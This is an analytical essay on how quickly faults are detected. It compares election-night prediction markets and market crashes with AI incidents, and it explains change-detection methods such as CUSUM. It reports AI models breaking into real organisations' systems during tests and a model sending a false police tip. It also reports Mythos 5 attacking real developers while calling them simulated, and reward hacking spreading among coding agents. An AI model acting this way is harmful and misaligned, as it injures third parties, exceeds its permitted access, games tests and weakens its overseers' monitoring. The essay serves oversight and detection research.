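Transcripts often include a model's written reasoning, which should help a monitor tell harmless actions from harmful ones. In October, AISI (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the original test to study why it had acted as it did in the incident (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and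 gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

A program that checks transcripts for whether the agent knowingly harmed anyone would therefore miss the attack if it accepted the agent's confident claim that the maintainer is fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

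### Break-ins found by searching old transcripts

In the summer's other incidents, neither the developer nor the affected organisations seem to have noticed anything at the time. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had not detected the activity. Outsiders can therefore have the first evidence of an incident without knowing it.

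Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the break-in to January, at least six months before staff found it.

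| Incident | Start | Recognition | What led to it | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | Collecting transcripts for METR | 9 September 2026 |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. | 28 September 2026 | Not explained by the police | 9 October 2026 |
| AISI test | 25 July 2026 | Morning of 28 July 2026 | Alert about outgoing data | 4 August 2026 |

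Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing of similar or greater severity. The police tip, discovered 19 days after Anthropic published this result, does not contradict it because Anthropic regarded the tip as less severe.

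### Why rare actions barely change an overall rate

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and 2% of them fail. If one agent sends a false tip to the police and the company counts it as a failure, the rate rises from 2% to 2.0001%. The daily number of failures varies far more than that by chance, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), or 140, where n is the number of tasks and p is the normal failure rate. The company would need about 280 extra failures in one day to see a rise of two standard deviations. If its software counts the false tip as a completed task, the failure rate doesn't rise at all.

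Reading transcripts at random is not much better. With four break-ins among 481 million transcripts, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of including one. Knowing where to look greatly improves the odds. The first search found three cases in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, compared with one in 120 million for the wider collection. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, so tests from one supplier are a natural group to monitor separately.

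In AISI's incident, agents went beyond the test's scope in 8% of all runs and 21% of those with Mythos 5, so a running count of such actions would have shown the problem within days, even without a sophisticated statistical test. The number of challenges solved would not have shown it, since breaking the rules is one way to try to solve a challenge. The 21% is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. Later agents found and reused accounts that this agent had left behind, which is one way misconduct can spread among agents.

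After the incident, AISI searched around 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Even if a search of that size found nothing, serious actions could still occur at a low rate. If a fraction p of transcripts contains a serious action, the chance that n independent transcripts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, or one in 13,000 here. Finding nothing would therefore be good evidence against any higher rate, but only if the search recognised every case. If it recognised half of them, the limit would be about one in 6,700. A search can also miss cases by leaving out transcripts, as Anthropic's first search did.

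### What Anthropic changed

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones as they happen. It looks for a model that aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should help with cases like the four break-ins, where the internet connection was a mistake. It is less clear whether the classifier would have caught the police tip, because Haiku was supposed to be on the web and had nothing to escape from. The AISI agent also had permission to use the internet.

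Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it should not have reached. It did find faulty settings that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations in October. The company also ended the process that had sent Haiku to random web pages, and said it had improved its monitoring to catch such behaviour reliably. Suspending access protects strangers even if nobody recognises a bad action in time. However, tests without the live web resemble real use less closely, which is why AISI still allows access when staff can justify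 it. The suspension also covers only evaluations, and some of the actions in Anthropic's October report happened during internal use.

### METR's review of the risk report

Whether these incidents point to a larger hidden problem depends partly on how much Anthropic's monitoring would reveal. In its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The false tip and the AISI test both came after that date, and Anthropic did not identify the January break-in until August.

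METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if the number of known incidents stays the same.

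METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the methods would lead to a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. A verdict of "low" would then multiply the odds that the risk is low by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so it would add little evidence even if it were correct.

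There were specific reasons to doubt how much the monitoring covered. The contents list of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the document, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had previously given METR (2026) an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to review.

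## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each row lists the signal that moved first, the signal that moved later, and whether the first signal was correct. The delays are not directly comparable, because some are the time between two signals crossing a threshold and others are the time from the start of a fault to its discovery.

| Case | Moved first | Moved late | Delay | Was the early movement right? |
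|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida 2000, call for Gore | Networks' calls | Their withdrawal | About two hours | No |
| Florida 2000, call for Bush | Networks' calls | News of the Volusia error | At least 52 minutes | Right winner, but too little evidence for a call |
| Brexit vote 2016 | Results compared with expected shares | Betfair and the pound | About three hours | Yes |
| United States 2020 | Betfair's odds on Trump | The same odds, as Biden recovered | About ten hours | No |
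| United States 2024 | Polymarket | The AP's declaration | Over five hours, by a stricter standard | Yes |
| Romania 2025 | Model comparing precincts | Prediction markets | 7 to 25 minutes | Yes |
| Peru 2026 | Fujimori's price, falling | The same price, recovering | About a day | No, in a very close race |
| Brazil 2026, first round | Kalshi and Polymarket | Coelho's projection | 62 minutes | Yes |
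| Brazil 2026, runoff | Arvor's projection | Kalshi and Polymarket | 69 minutes | Yes |
| Flash crash 2010 | E-mini futures | Reports of SPY trades | Up to 90 seconds | No |
| Share crash 2015 | SPY and E-mini futures | S&P 500 index | Over 15 minutes for some shares | Right direction, but some funds fell much too far |
| Sterling crash 2016 | The pound on trading platforms | Futures stuck at their limit | About two minutes | Mostly no: three-quarters of the fall reversed |
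| GPT-4o 2025 | Testers' unease | Ratings and A/B test, which stayed good | Three days from release to recognition | Yes |
| Claude 2025 | Users' complaints | Anthropic's evaluations | 30 days from first fault to its fix | Yes, though some complaints may have been chance |
| Codex 2025 | Users' complaints | OpenAI's main metrics | Not published | Partly |
| Claude Code 2026 | Users' complaints | Internal tests | 4 to 34 days | Yes |
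| GPT-6 Astra in Codex 2026 | Users' complaints | OpenAI's diagnosis | Nine days at most | Yes |
| Fourth Claude break-in 2026 | Nothing anyone noticed | Anthropic's search | At least six months | Not applicable |
| False police tip 2026 | The police spam filter | Anthropic's discovery | 72 days | Yes, perhaps by luck |
| AISI test 2026 | Possibly outsiders' suspicions | AISI's security alert | About three days | Yes |

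The earliest signals were not reliably correct. In six of the election rows, a price or a network's call moved first. Three of those movements pointed to the loser, and the call for Bush named the winner without enough evidence. The projections that moved first in the other three rows were all correct, but people rarely write up early projections that turn out to be wrong.

Price jumps of the same size can also turn out very differently. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) compares two jumps in Trump's price on Polymarket, using measurements by Tsang and Yang. The price rose 11 points around the June 2024 debate, but four hours later it was only two points above where it started. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, it rose by almost exactly as much and stayed there, so the size of the first move could not have shown which rise would last.

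### Where the delays arose

In several cases, the evidence existed but nobody had collected it. During the two-hour suspension in Brazil, the tally sheets hung on the doors of thousands of polling places. Anthropic had the transcripts of the false police tip and the January break-in, but no particular reason to read them. The people who distrusted the pull request in AISI's test did not know whom to tell. A better formula for combining evidence would not have helped in any of these cases.

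In other cases, the evidence reached the aggregate signal but hardly changed it. For more than three weeks, the first Claude fault of August 2025 affected fewer than one in 100 requests to Sonnet 4. Similarly, a fall in one company's share price to a cent barely moves an index. In 2015, the S&P 500 index included out-of-date prices for shares that had not yet opened. This causes a lag in the strict sense, because the index catches up once every share has opened. The ratings of GPT-4o, by contrast, measured whether people liked an answer, so they might never have shown that the answers had got worse, however long OpenAI waited.

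Traders and analysts also misread evidence they had. They seem to have overlooked that pieces of evidence were correlated on Brexit night and shared a source in the Florida case. In the 2020 US election and Brazil's runoff, they probably corrected too little for unrepresentative counts that overstated support for the eventual loser. Biden began as the favourite, so the early count moved the price away from the right answer. Lula began at about 18%, so the count kept the price near the wrong answer. The US case therefore counts as a mistake and the Brazilian case as a delay, although the cause may have been the same.

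In the three financial crashes, the main problem was that people stopped trading. Dealers who could not check a price or hedge a risk withdrew their offers, and the remaining prices were a poor guide to value. The speed of the crashes was a result of this withdrawal, because prices fall fastest when nobody is left to buy.

### Prices that move part of the way

Even when traders have the evidence and are free to act on it, a price may react at once and stop short. In the basketball games that Angelini and De Angelis studied, prices moved only about 64% as far within a minute as the evidence justified. That figure is the slope β in the regression

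Δp = α + βΔq + controls,

where Δp is the change in the Kalshi price within a minute and Δq is the change in the estimated chance of winning. If traders took in news fully within the minute, β would be 1.

A ten-point shortfall (Δq − Δp) predicted a further move of 2.0 points over five minutes and 2.4 points over fifteen. Subtracting later changes in the benchmark raised these estimates to 4.6 and 4.8 points.

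It is fairly clear that some shortfall exists, but less clear how large it is. Noise in the benchmark would push β below 1 even if traders reacted perfectly. The benchmark uses only the score and the clock, so it misses events such as an injury to a star player, and its forecasts were no more accurate overall than the market's. Noise that was unrelated to real changes in the chance of winning, and three-quarters as large as those changes, could produce a β of 0.64 by itself.

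Angelini and De Angelis answer that noise alone would not predict later price movements. This argument is more convincing for the smaller pair of figures. If the benchmark rises by mistake and then corrects itself, subtracting the correction makes the price appear to catch up even if it never moved. Measuring only the price's own drift avoids this problem. When the benchmark rises by ten points, the price rises by 6.4 within the minute, and the remaining gap of 3.6 predicts a further rise of only about 0.7 points over the next five minutes. By that measure, prices made roughly nine-tenths of their five-minute move in the first minute.

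Other checks support the basic finding. Across five versions of the benchmark, β ranged from 0.64 to 0.70, and it was about 0.66 after leaving out minutes with old quotes or wide gaps between buying and selling prices. Near the end of close games, β fell to about 0.51.

Prices also fell further short when trading was thin. Conspicuous events such as lead changes normally left a smaller shortfall than other news, but this difference shrank as trading thinned and eventually reversed. These effects are statistically clear but small. When trading was one standard deviation thinner than average, the shortfall was about 0.15 points larger, whereas a lead change typically moved the price by 4.5 points.

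The drift would have been hard to profit from, so traders had little incentive to correct the error, which may be why it lasted. A trader following the gap would have made 0.4 cents per contract by always dealing at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, but would have lost 1.2 cents at the actual prices. Trading costs of that size cannot explain the Brazilian runoff, where buyers of Lula contracts had an expected profit of 18 cents by Arvor's projection.

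Studies of football have found much less underreaction. Croxson and Reade (2013), in *Information and Efficiency*, looked at goals scored just before half-time. Almost nothing relevant happens during the break, so prices would keep drifting through it only if they had not fully adjusted to the goal. They concluded that prices update "swiftly and fully".

*How Market Prices React to Information* (Gauriot and Page, 2020) points out that the earlier study covered only 53 matches. It uses Betfair prices from 7,703 matches and looks at shots that hit the goalpost. Of 5,176 such shots, 970 went in and 4,206 bounced away. Whether such a shot goes in is close to luck, so comparing shots from nearly the same spot isolates the effect of the goal. On average, buying the scoring team's contract just after the goal made no unusual profit, which means that the price had already moved by about the right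 amount. The exception was large shocks towards the end of a match, when prices moved too little. The version published in 2026 describes this underreaction as short-lived.

Differences between football and basketball could explain the contrast. Goals are rare, everyone can see which team they help, and traders staked an average of £1.8 million on each match in the goalpost study, while basketball produces a stream of small changes. But the football studies also do not have to estimate the chance of winning minute by minute, so noise in such an estimate cannot exaggerate the underreaction. Together with the modest price drift in basketball, this suggests that underreaction in busy markets is usually slight and lasts minutes. Such underreaction cannot by itself explain the delays of 69 minutes in Brazil and three hours on Brexit night.

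An election result is harder to interpret than a goal. Everyone noticed that Leave had won Sunderland, but inferring the national result from this required a table of expected local results and an assumption about how results were correlated across areas.

### When traders' stakes are limited

A price can move too little even if every trader reads the news correctly. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows mathematically that this happens when traders can invest only a limited amount, and that the shortfall is larger the more their prior beliefs differ.

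In Manski's model of traders with fixed budgets, for example, the price equals the share of the money held by people whose estimates are above it. Suppose everyone has the same budget and the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the price is 0.50. News then arrives that is nine times as likely if the event is going to happen than if it is not. All the traders multiply their odds by nine, so someone who started at 0.50 is now at 0.90.

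The price rises only to 0.75. At a higher price, optimists can buy fewer contracts with their money, while pessimists can buy more of the opposite contract. To push the price to 0.90, the news would have to be 81 times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. A measure based on when the price crosses a threshold would make this market look late, even though no trader was slow to react.

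PredictIt's $850 limit fits this explanation, and Kalshi's position limits may have had some effect. However, Ottaviani and Sørensen got the same result without limits when traders become less averse to risk as they grow richer. The explanation requires traders to disagree widely beforehand, but the trade records from Brazil and Brexit night do not show how much they disagreed.

### Why an average of sensible forecasts moves too little

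Averaging causes a similar shortfall, and this one needs no trading at all. Suppose many forecasters each receive their own noisy reading of some quantity. Each gives the new reading a weight of G and keeps a weight of 1 − G on the old forecast. When someone averages the forecasts, the noise in the readings cancels out, and the new average is G times the truth plus 1 − G times the old average. Rearranging this gives a relation that Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used to test real forecasts:

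average error = ((1 − G)/G) × revision.

The error is the truth minus the new average, and the revision is the new average minus the old one.

Suppose the truth moves from 0 to 10 and G is 0.4. The average forecast moves to 4, so the revision is 4 and the error is 6, which matches (0.6/0.4) × 4. Moving 40% of the way is each forecaster's best response to a single reading this noisy, but somebody who saw 25 independent readings should move much further. A weight of 0.4 means that one reading is worth two-thirds as much as the prior. Twenty-five readings are worth 16.7 times as much as the prior, so their weight should be 16.7/17.7, or 0.94, and the best estimate is about 9.4. Averaging the forecasts removes the noise, but the average still moves only 40% of the way.

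If the forecasters give each later reading the same weight, the average goes from 4 to 6.4, 7.8, 8.7 and 9.2. Because each update moves it only part of the way, the average doesn't pass 9 until the fifth round, although the evidence from the first round already justified 9.4.

An analyst can use this relation to estimate G from published forecasts and outcomes, without seeing what any forecaster knew. If the average forecast already contained all the available information, its revisions would not predict its errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found "pervasive evidence" of rigidity among professional forecasters and others, in American and international data. People revise economic forecasts much less often than traders revise prices, so the study supports the mechanism but not any particular delay on an election night.

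The mechanism also depends on people having different evidence. If all 25 forecasters saw the same reading, the evidence would justify only 4, and the average would be right. If the errors in their readings had a correlation of 0.3, the pooled readings would justify about 6.7. On election nights, most traders watch the same count, so they have little private evidence to pool. Traders can also see the price and learn from it, while survey respondents cannot. Averaging therefore explains little of the lag in Brazil or on Brexit night.

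It fits the AI cases better. A person who got two odd answers from Claude in August 2025 could reasonably have blamed the prompt or bad luck and barely changed their opinion. Thousands of people reasoning this way would hardly move an average rating, even if reading their conversations side by side would have made a fault obvious. The GPT-4o testers who felt that something was slightly off may have been in the same position. OpenAI has not published how many there were or whether they shared their impressions with each other.

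### Too little from strong evidence, too much from weak

The explanations so far deal mostly with signals that move too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) offers one that could cover both the nights when signals were late and the nights when they were mistaken. It argues that people usually know which way news points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat it as moderately strong. As a result, they change their minds too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence.

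In one experiment, economists showed 500 people a card drawn from one of two decks and asked them to estimate the chance that it came from each. The green deck had more spades and the purple deck more diamonds, and the economists varied the strength of the evidence by changing the number of spades and diamonds. People acted as if a card were about twice as informative as it was when the decks were almost alike, and reacted too little when the decks were very different.

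In another experiment, 500 basketball fans learned a team's chance of winning in a given game situation, then learned whether the next shot went in, and gave a new estimate. A basket is stronger evidence of who will win when it comes late in the game. The fans understood this but adjusted for it too little, giving first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

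For real markets, the economists used a test that needs no estimate of the true probability. It compares how much a price moves with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). If a price goes from 0.50 to 0.53 and back, movement is 0.0018 but uncertainty has not fallen. For someone who uses evidence correctly, movement and the fall in uncertainty should be equal on average over many events.

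Augenblick and colleagues applied this to more than five million Betfair transactions from about 260,000 matches in five sports. Prices moved too much early in matches, when events are weak evidence of who will win, and generally too little near the end. Prices of S&P 500 options followed a similar pattern. They moved too much months before the options expired and too little, or about the right amount, in the last two weeks.

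This partly agrees with the Kalshi study, where prices underreacted most in the tense final minutes. But Angelini and De Angelis found that prices underreacted throughout the game, while Augenblick and colleagues found that prices moved too much early on. Noise in the Kalshi benchmark could explain the difference, since it would make prices look slow to react at every stage. Traders on Kalshi in 2025 may also have behaved differently from those on Betfair a decade or more earlier.

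We can roughly check how well the idea fits the election nights. Let S be the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In a formula fitted to the card experiment, the strength people perceive is 0.88 × S^0.76.

The theory predicts a delay in the Brexit market if traders weighed the results together, but an overreaction if they took them one at a time. A trader who started at 10% needed evidence with a ratio of 171 to reach 95%. By this formula, the combined evidence would have felt like a ratio of only 21, and the trader would have stopped at 70%, which resembles the sluggishness on the night. But the results arrived one area at a time. If 16 equally informative results together had a ratio of 171, each would have had a weak ratio of about 1.4. A trader who took them singly would have overrated every one and ended at 98%. The theory therefore cannot explain the Brexit lag without evidence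 of how traders weighed the results.

Brazil's runoff fits the theory better because Arvor's first projection was a single, very strong piece of evidence. However, the theory assumes that people notice the information, and few traders may have seen the website.

People's tendency to read too much into weak evidence explains little of the betting on the 2020 election, because the formula produces far too small an effect. If the early leads in the Midwest had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, gamblers would have treated it as 1.16, enough to raise Trump's chance from 31% to 34%, but his price reached 79%. The gamblers made a systematic error about which votes had been counted, and Augenblick and colleagues say that their theory does not cover biased estimates of the strength of evidence. The theory also does not cover the Gore call in Florida, where a computer model produced a figure of 99.5% from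 faulty inputs.

Other research draws the line between overreaction and underreaction elsewhere. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction in complex settings with noisy signals. The Brexit count fits that description well, yet prices there were slow. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people given the same information underreacted when judging the underlying situation and overreacted when revising a forecast. A trader on election night has to make both kinds of judgment. Psychology probably contributed to some of these delays, but no single rule predicts on which nights prices will be slow and on which they will go wrong.

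### Were these cases chosen because they were slow?

Most of the cases became known because somebody noticed a delay or a mistake. Researchers have little reason to write a paper about an evening when prices kept up with the count. This selection can exaggerate the lag, because even a market that isn't slow on average will have slow nights. Suppose that prices and a good projection cross 0.9 at the same time on average, but that on any one night chance typically separates them by 30 minutes in either direction. Among 20 such nights, the slowest would be about 56 minutes late. Someone who studied only that night would find a lag close to the one in Brazil.

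Analysts also built most of the benchmarks after the events. When several methods are reasonable, choosing the one that reached the right answer soonest makes the market look slowest. On Brexit night, every input was public before the count, and Auld reports that the markets were still hours late under other reasonable assumptions. These checks guard against choosing numbers to make the market look slow, but the study covers only one night, and a dramatic one.

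The objection mostly doesn't apply to the sports studies. Angelini and De Angelis included games from a 13-month period regardless of whether prices were slow. They estimated each game's benchmark from other games, and in one version only from earlier ones. The football studies selected matches by when a goal was scored or where a shot landed. Augenblick and colleagues needed no benchmark for their market tests and registered their experimental predictions in advance. These results establish that prices sometimes move too little at first, usually by a modest amount and for minutes, but not how often a market falls an hour behind.

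Some of the evidence from the crashes is also less vulnerable to hindsight. The benchmark for the S&P 500 in August 2015 came from recorded trades in the same shares at the same time, so it could be little improved with hindsight. Andersen and Bondarenko tested VPIN on ordinary days as well as on the day of the crash, and so found that its supposed warning was common.

The Brazilian evidence depends less on hindsight. Arvor published its projection during the count, and Coelho also examined nights on which markets kept pace or were faster. The markets' lag in the runoff is therefore harder to dismiss as an artifact of the benchmark. But five or six elections are too few to estimate how often markets lag, and choosing Arvor from among the projections still required hindsight.

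All of the measured delays in the AI cases come from incidents that were already known. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered a whole collection instead of known incidents, but it counted break-ins and did not measure how quickly the company would normally notice one. Relying on known incidents may also bias the delays in the opposite direction from the market cases, making them look too short. A market's lag ends when the result is known, so even a very slow night enters the record. An AI incident enters it only after somebody has found it, so the incidents that have gone unnoticed longest are missing from the table.

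## Detecting a change early without too many false alarms

To find faults sooner, a company can use software that monitors its metrics and raises an alert when one changes. But metrics also move by chance, which can cause false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) write in *Beyond boundaries* that people who want to detect changes quickly often become "trigger-happy", while those who try too hard to avoid false alarms find out late. VPIN, the disputed warning of the 2010 flash crash, would have given too many false alarms. Statisticians who study sequential change detection look for the rule with the shortest delay at a given rate of false alarms.

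### Adding up weak evidence

The simplest rule raises an alert when a single reading is extreme, for example more than three standard deviations above normal. Factories have used charts based on this idea since the 1930s. The rule ignores all earlier readings, so it can take a very long time to detect a small but lasting change.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the evidence instead. After each reading, the total S becomes

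S = max(0, S + evidence for a change),

and the alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. The method is called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". The evidence is the natural logarithm of the reading's likelihood ratio, comparing a change with no change.

Suppose a metric normally averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average to 1. If the readings follow a bell curve, the evidence of a fault from a reading x is x − 0.5. In this invented run, the fault begins after the third reading and the threshold is 4.

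| Number | Reading | Evidence | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The alarm sounds at the eighth reading, the fifth since the fault began. No single reading reaches even two standard deviations, so the simpler rule would not have raised an alert.

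The total must not fall below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would hide a later fault. Without a fault, the evidence averages −0.5 per reading, so without this limit a year of hourly readings would bring the total to about −4,400. After a fault, the total would need another year to climb back to zero.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show how much CUSUM's results depend on its threshold. In their simulated example, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, too little to see on a chart. CUSUM detected the change 60 readings later with a threshold of 2, but gave a false alarm at reading 112 when the threshold was 1. The 60-reading delay was short by chance, since the average delay for such a small change is more than 180 readings.

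### What a shorter delay costs

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved how good the best possible trade-off is. Let T be the average time between false alarms that a company will tolerate, and let δ be the size of the change in standard deviations. When T is large, the best achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(T) / (δ²/2).

The denominator is the average evidence per reading after the change, and ln(T) is a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare, where T is the tolerated time between them. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of T and shrinks as the change becomes more distinct.

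Lorden measured delay in the worst case, because no rule is fastest for every possible starting time. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay, and fifteen years later George Moustakides proved that no rule does better.

For hourly readings and a change of one standard deviation, the formula gives a delay of 14 hours with one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Making false alarms ten times rarer, at one per 10,000 hours, raises the delay only to 18 hours. But if other data dilute the signal so that the change looks half as large, the delay rises from 18 hours to 74.

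### One average or a hundred monitors

A company might monitor a service through 100 streams, each read once an hour, whose readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The company tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. It could run one CUSUM on the average of all the streams or a separate one on each.

Now one stream shifts by two standard deviations, which raises the average by 2/100, or 0.02. Averaging reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so the average has moved by 0.2 of its own standard deviations. The delay is 9.21/0.02, or about 460 hours.

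For separate monitors to give one false alarm per 10,000 hours in total, each can give only one per million hours. This raises the numerator from 9.21 to 13.82. But the monitor on the faulty stream gets the full shift of 2, so its delay is 13.82/2, or about seven hours.

If every stream shifts by 0.2 instead, monitoring the average works better than monitoring each stream separately. The average moves by two of its own standard deviations, while each separate monitor has only a small change to detect.

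| What changes | One monitor on the average | Separate monitors |
|---|---|---|
| One stream, by 2 | 460 hours | 7 hours |
| All 100 streams, by 0.2 | 5 hours | 691 hours for a typical one |

A company that doesn't know which fault to expect needs both kinds of monitor. If each kind is allowed half the false alarms, the two short delays grow by only about 20 minutes.

The long delays in the table are too pessimistic. For a change of 0.2, a threshold of about 5.1 is enough to limit false alarms to one per 10,000 hours, and using it instead of 9.2 cuts the delay from 460 hours to around 220. The 691-hour delay would also fall, to roughly 150 hours, because the threshold could be better chosen and the company needs only the first of its 100 monitors to sound. Even with these corrections, the wrong kind of monitor is about 30 times slower than the right kind in both cases.

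Simulations show the same reversal. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) compared separate monitors with a monitor that adds up the CUSUM totals of all the streams. The simulations used 100 streams, changes of one standard deviation and a false alarm rate of one per 5,000 readings.

| Streams affected | Delay with separate monitors | Delay with the sum |
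|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 52.1 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.0 |

Adding up the streams' CUSUM totals dilutes a fault in one stream much less than averaging their raw readings, because an unaffected stream's total cannot fall below zero and cancel the evidence from the faulty one. Averaging would take almost 500 readings to reveal a change in one stream.

In *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), which tested ten streams, separate monitors detected a change faster when it affected one or two streams, and monitoring the sum was faster when it affected three or more. In both studies, the sum becomes faster once the number of affected streams reaches a value slightly below the square root of the total. This is roughly because, if m of K streams shift by δ standard deviations, the average of all K shifts by mδ/√K of its own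 standard deviations, which is more than δ when m exceeds √K.

In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2013) tested two detectors running together on 400 streams, one tuned to changes in 2% of the streams and the other to changes in 33%. When two streams shifted by one standard deviation, the pair needed an average of 22.9 readings to detect the change, compared with 27.1 for a single detector tuned to 10%. When 100 streams shifted by 0.3 standard deviations, the pair needed 10.5 and the single detector 12.0.

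The same problem arises within a single AI agent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes each step of an agent's work with 43 numbers, of which only four measure how uncertain the model was about its words. Averaging all 43 would dilute a change in those four, so Dubey keeps separate CUSUM totals for the text, the uncertainty and the agent's actions, and uses the largest.

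Separate monitors might have helped with the first Claude fault of August 2025, but only if they had measured the quality of answers.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations above assume that the company knows how the readings behave both before and after the change. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls this assumption "extremely oversimplified". In a CUSUM tuned to a change of one standard deviation, only readings above 0.5 raise the total. If the real change is 0.4, the total tends to fall even after the fault begins, and an alarm comes only by chance. Lorden also studied a version that estimates the size of the change from the data, which avoids this problem but requires more computation.

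Averaging also helps less when the streams are correlated. If all 100 streams get busier at the same times of day, averaging cannot remove that variation. With a correlation of only 0.1 between streams, the standard deviation of the average is 0.33 instead of 0.1, and the delay given by the formula rises from five hours to 50. Liu and colleagues suggest modelling such regular patterns first and monitoring what is left over.

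### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Some faults start in one place and spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in AI agents that write computer programs. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid gave the agents problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task that could not be completed as specified.

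In the largest of 17 experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code.

When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share cheating after three rounds was 12%.

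An overall rate obscures this pattern. A rate of 11% could mean that all the agents had become somewhat more likely to cheat, or that about a fifth of them had cheating neighbours and cheated 44% of the time. If the dashboard counted only passed tests, the cheating would look like an improvement.

The delay is easiest to see in a larger company. Suppose it runs 40 networks of this size, where 2% of agents normally cheat, and cheating in one network jumps to 11%. Across the company, that adds about 23 cheating agents to the usual 205, a rise of 1.6 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Within the affected network, it adds 23 to the usual five, a rise of ten standard deviations. Three rounds later, when 30% of that network is cheating, the company-wide count would be five standard deviations above normal. Monitoring each network separately could therefore give a clear warning three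 rounds earlier.

Those rounds matter if each cheat encourages more. In another experiment, catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

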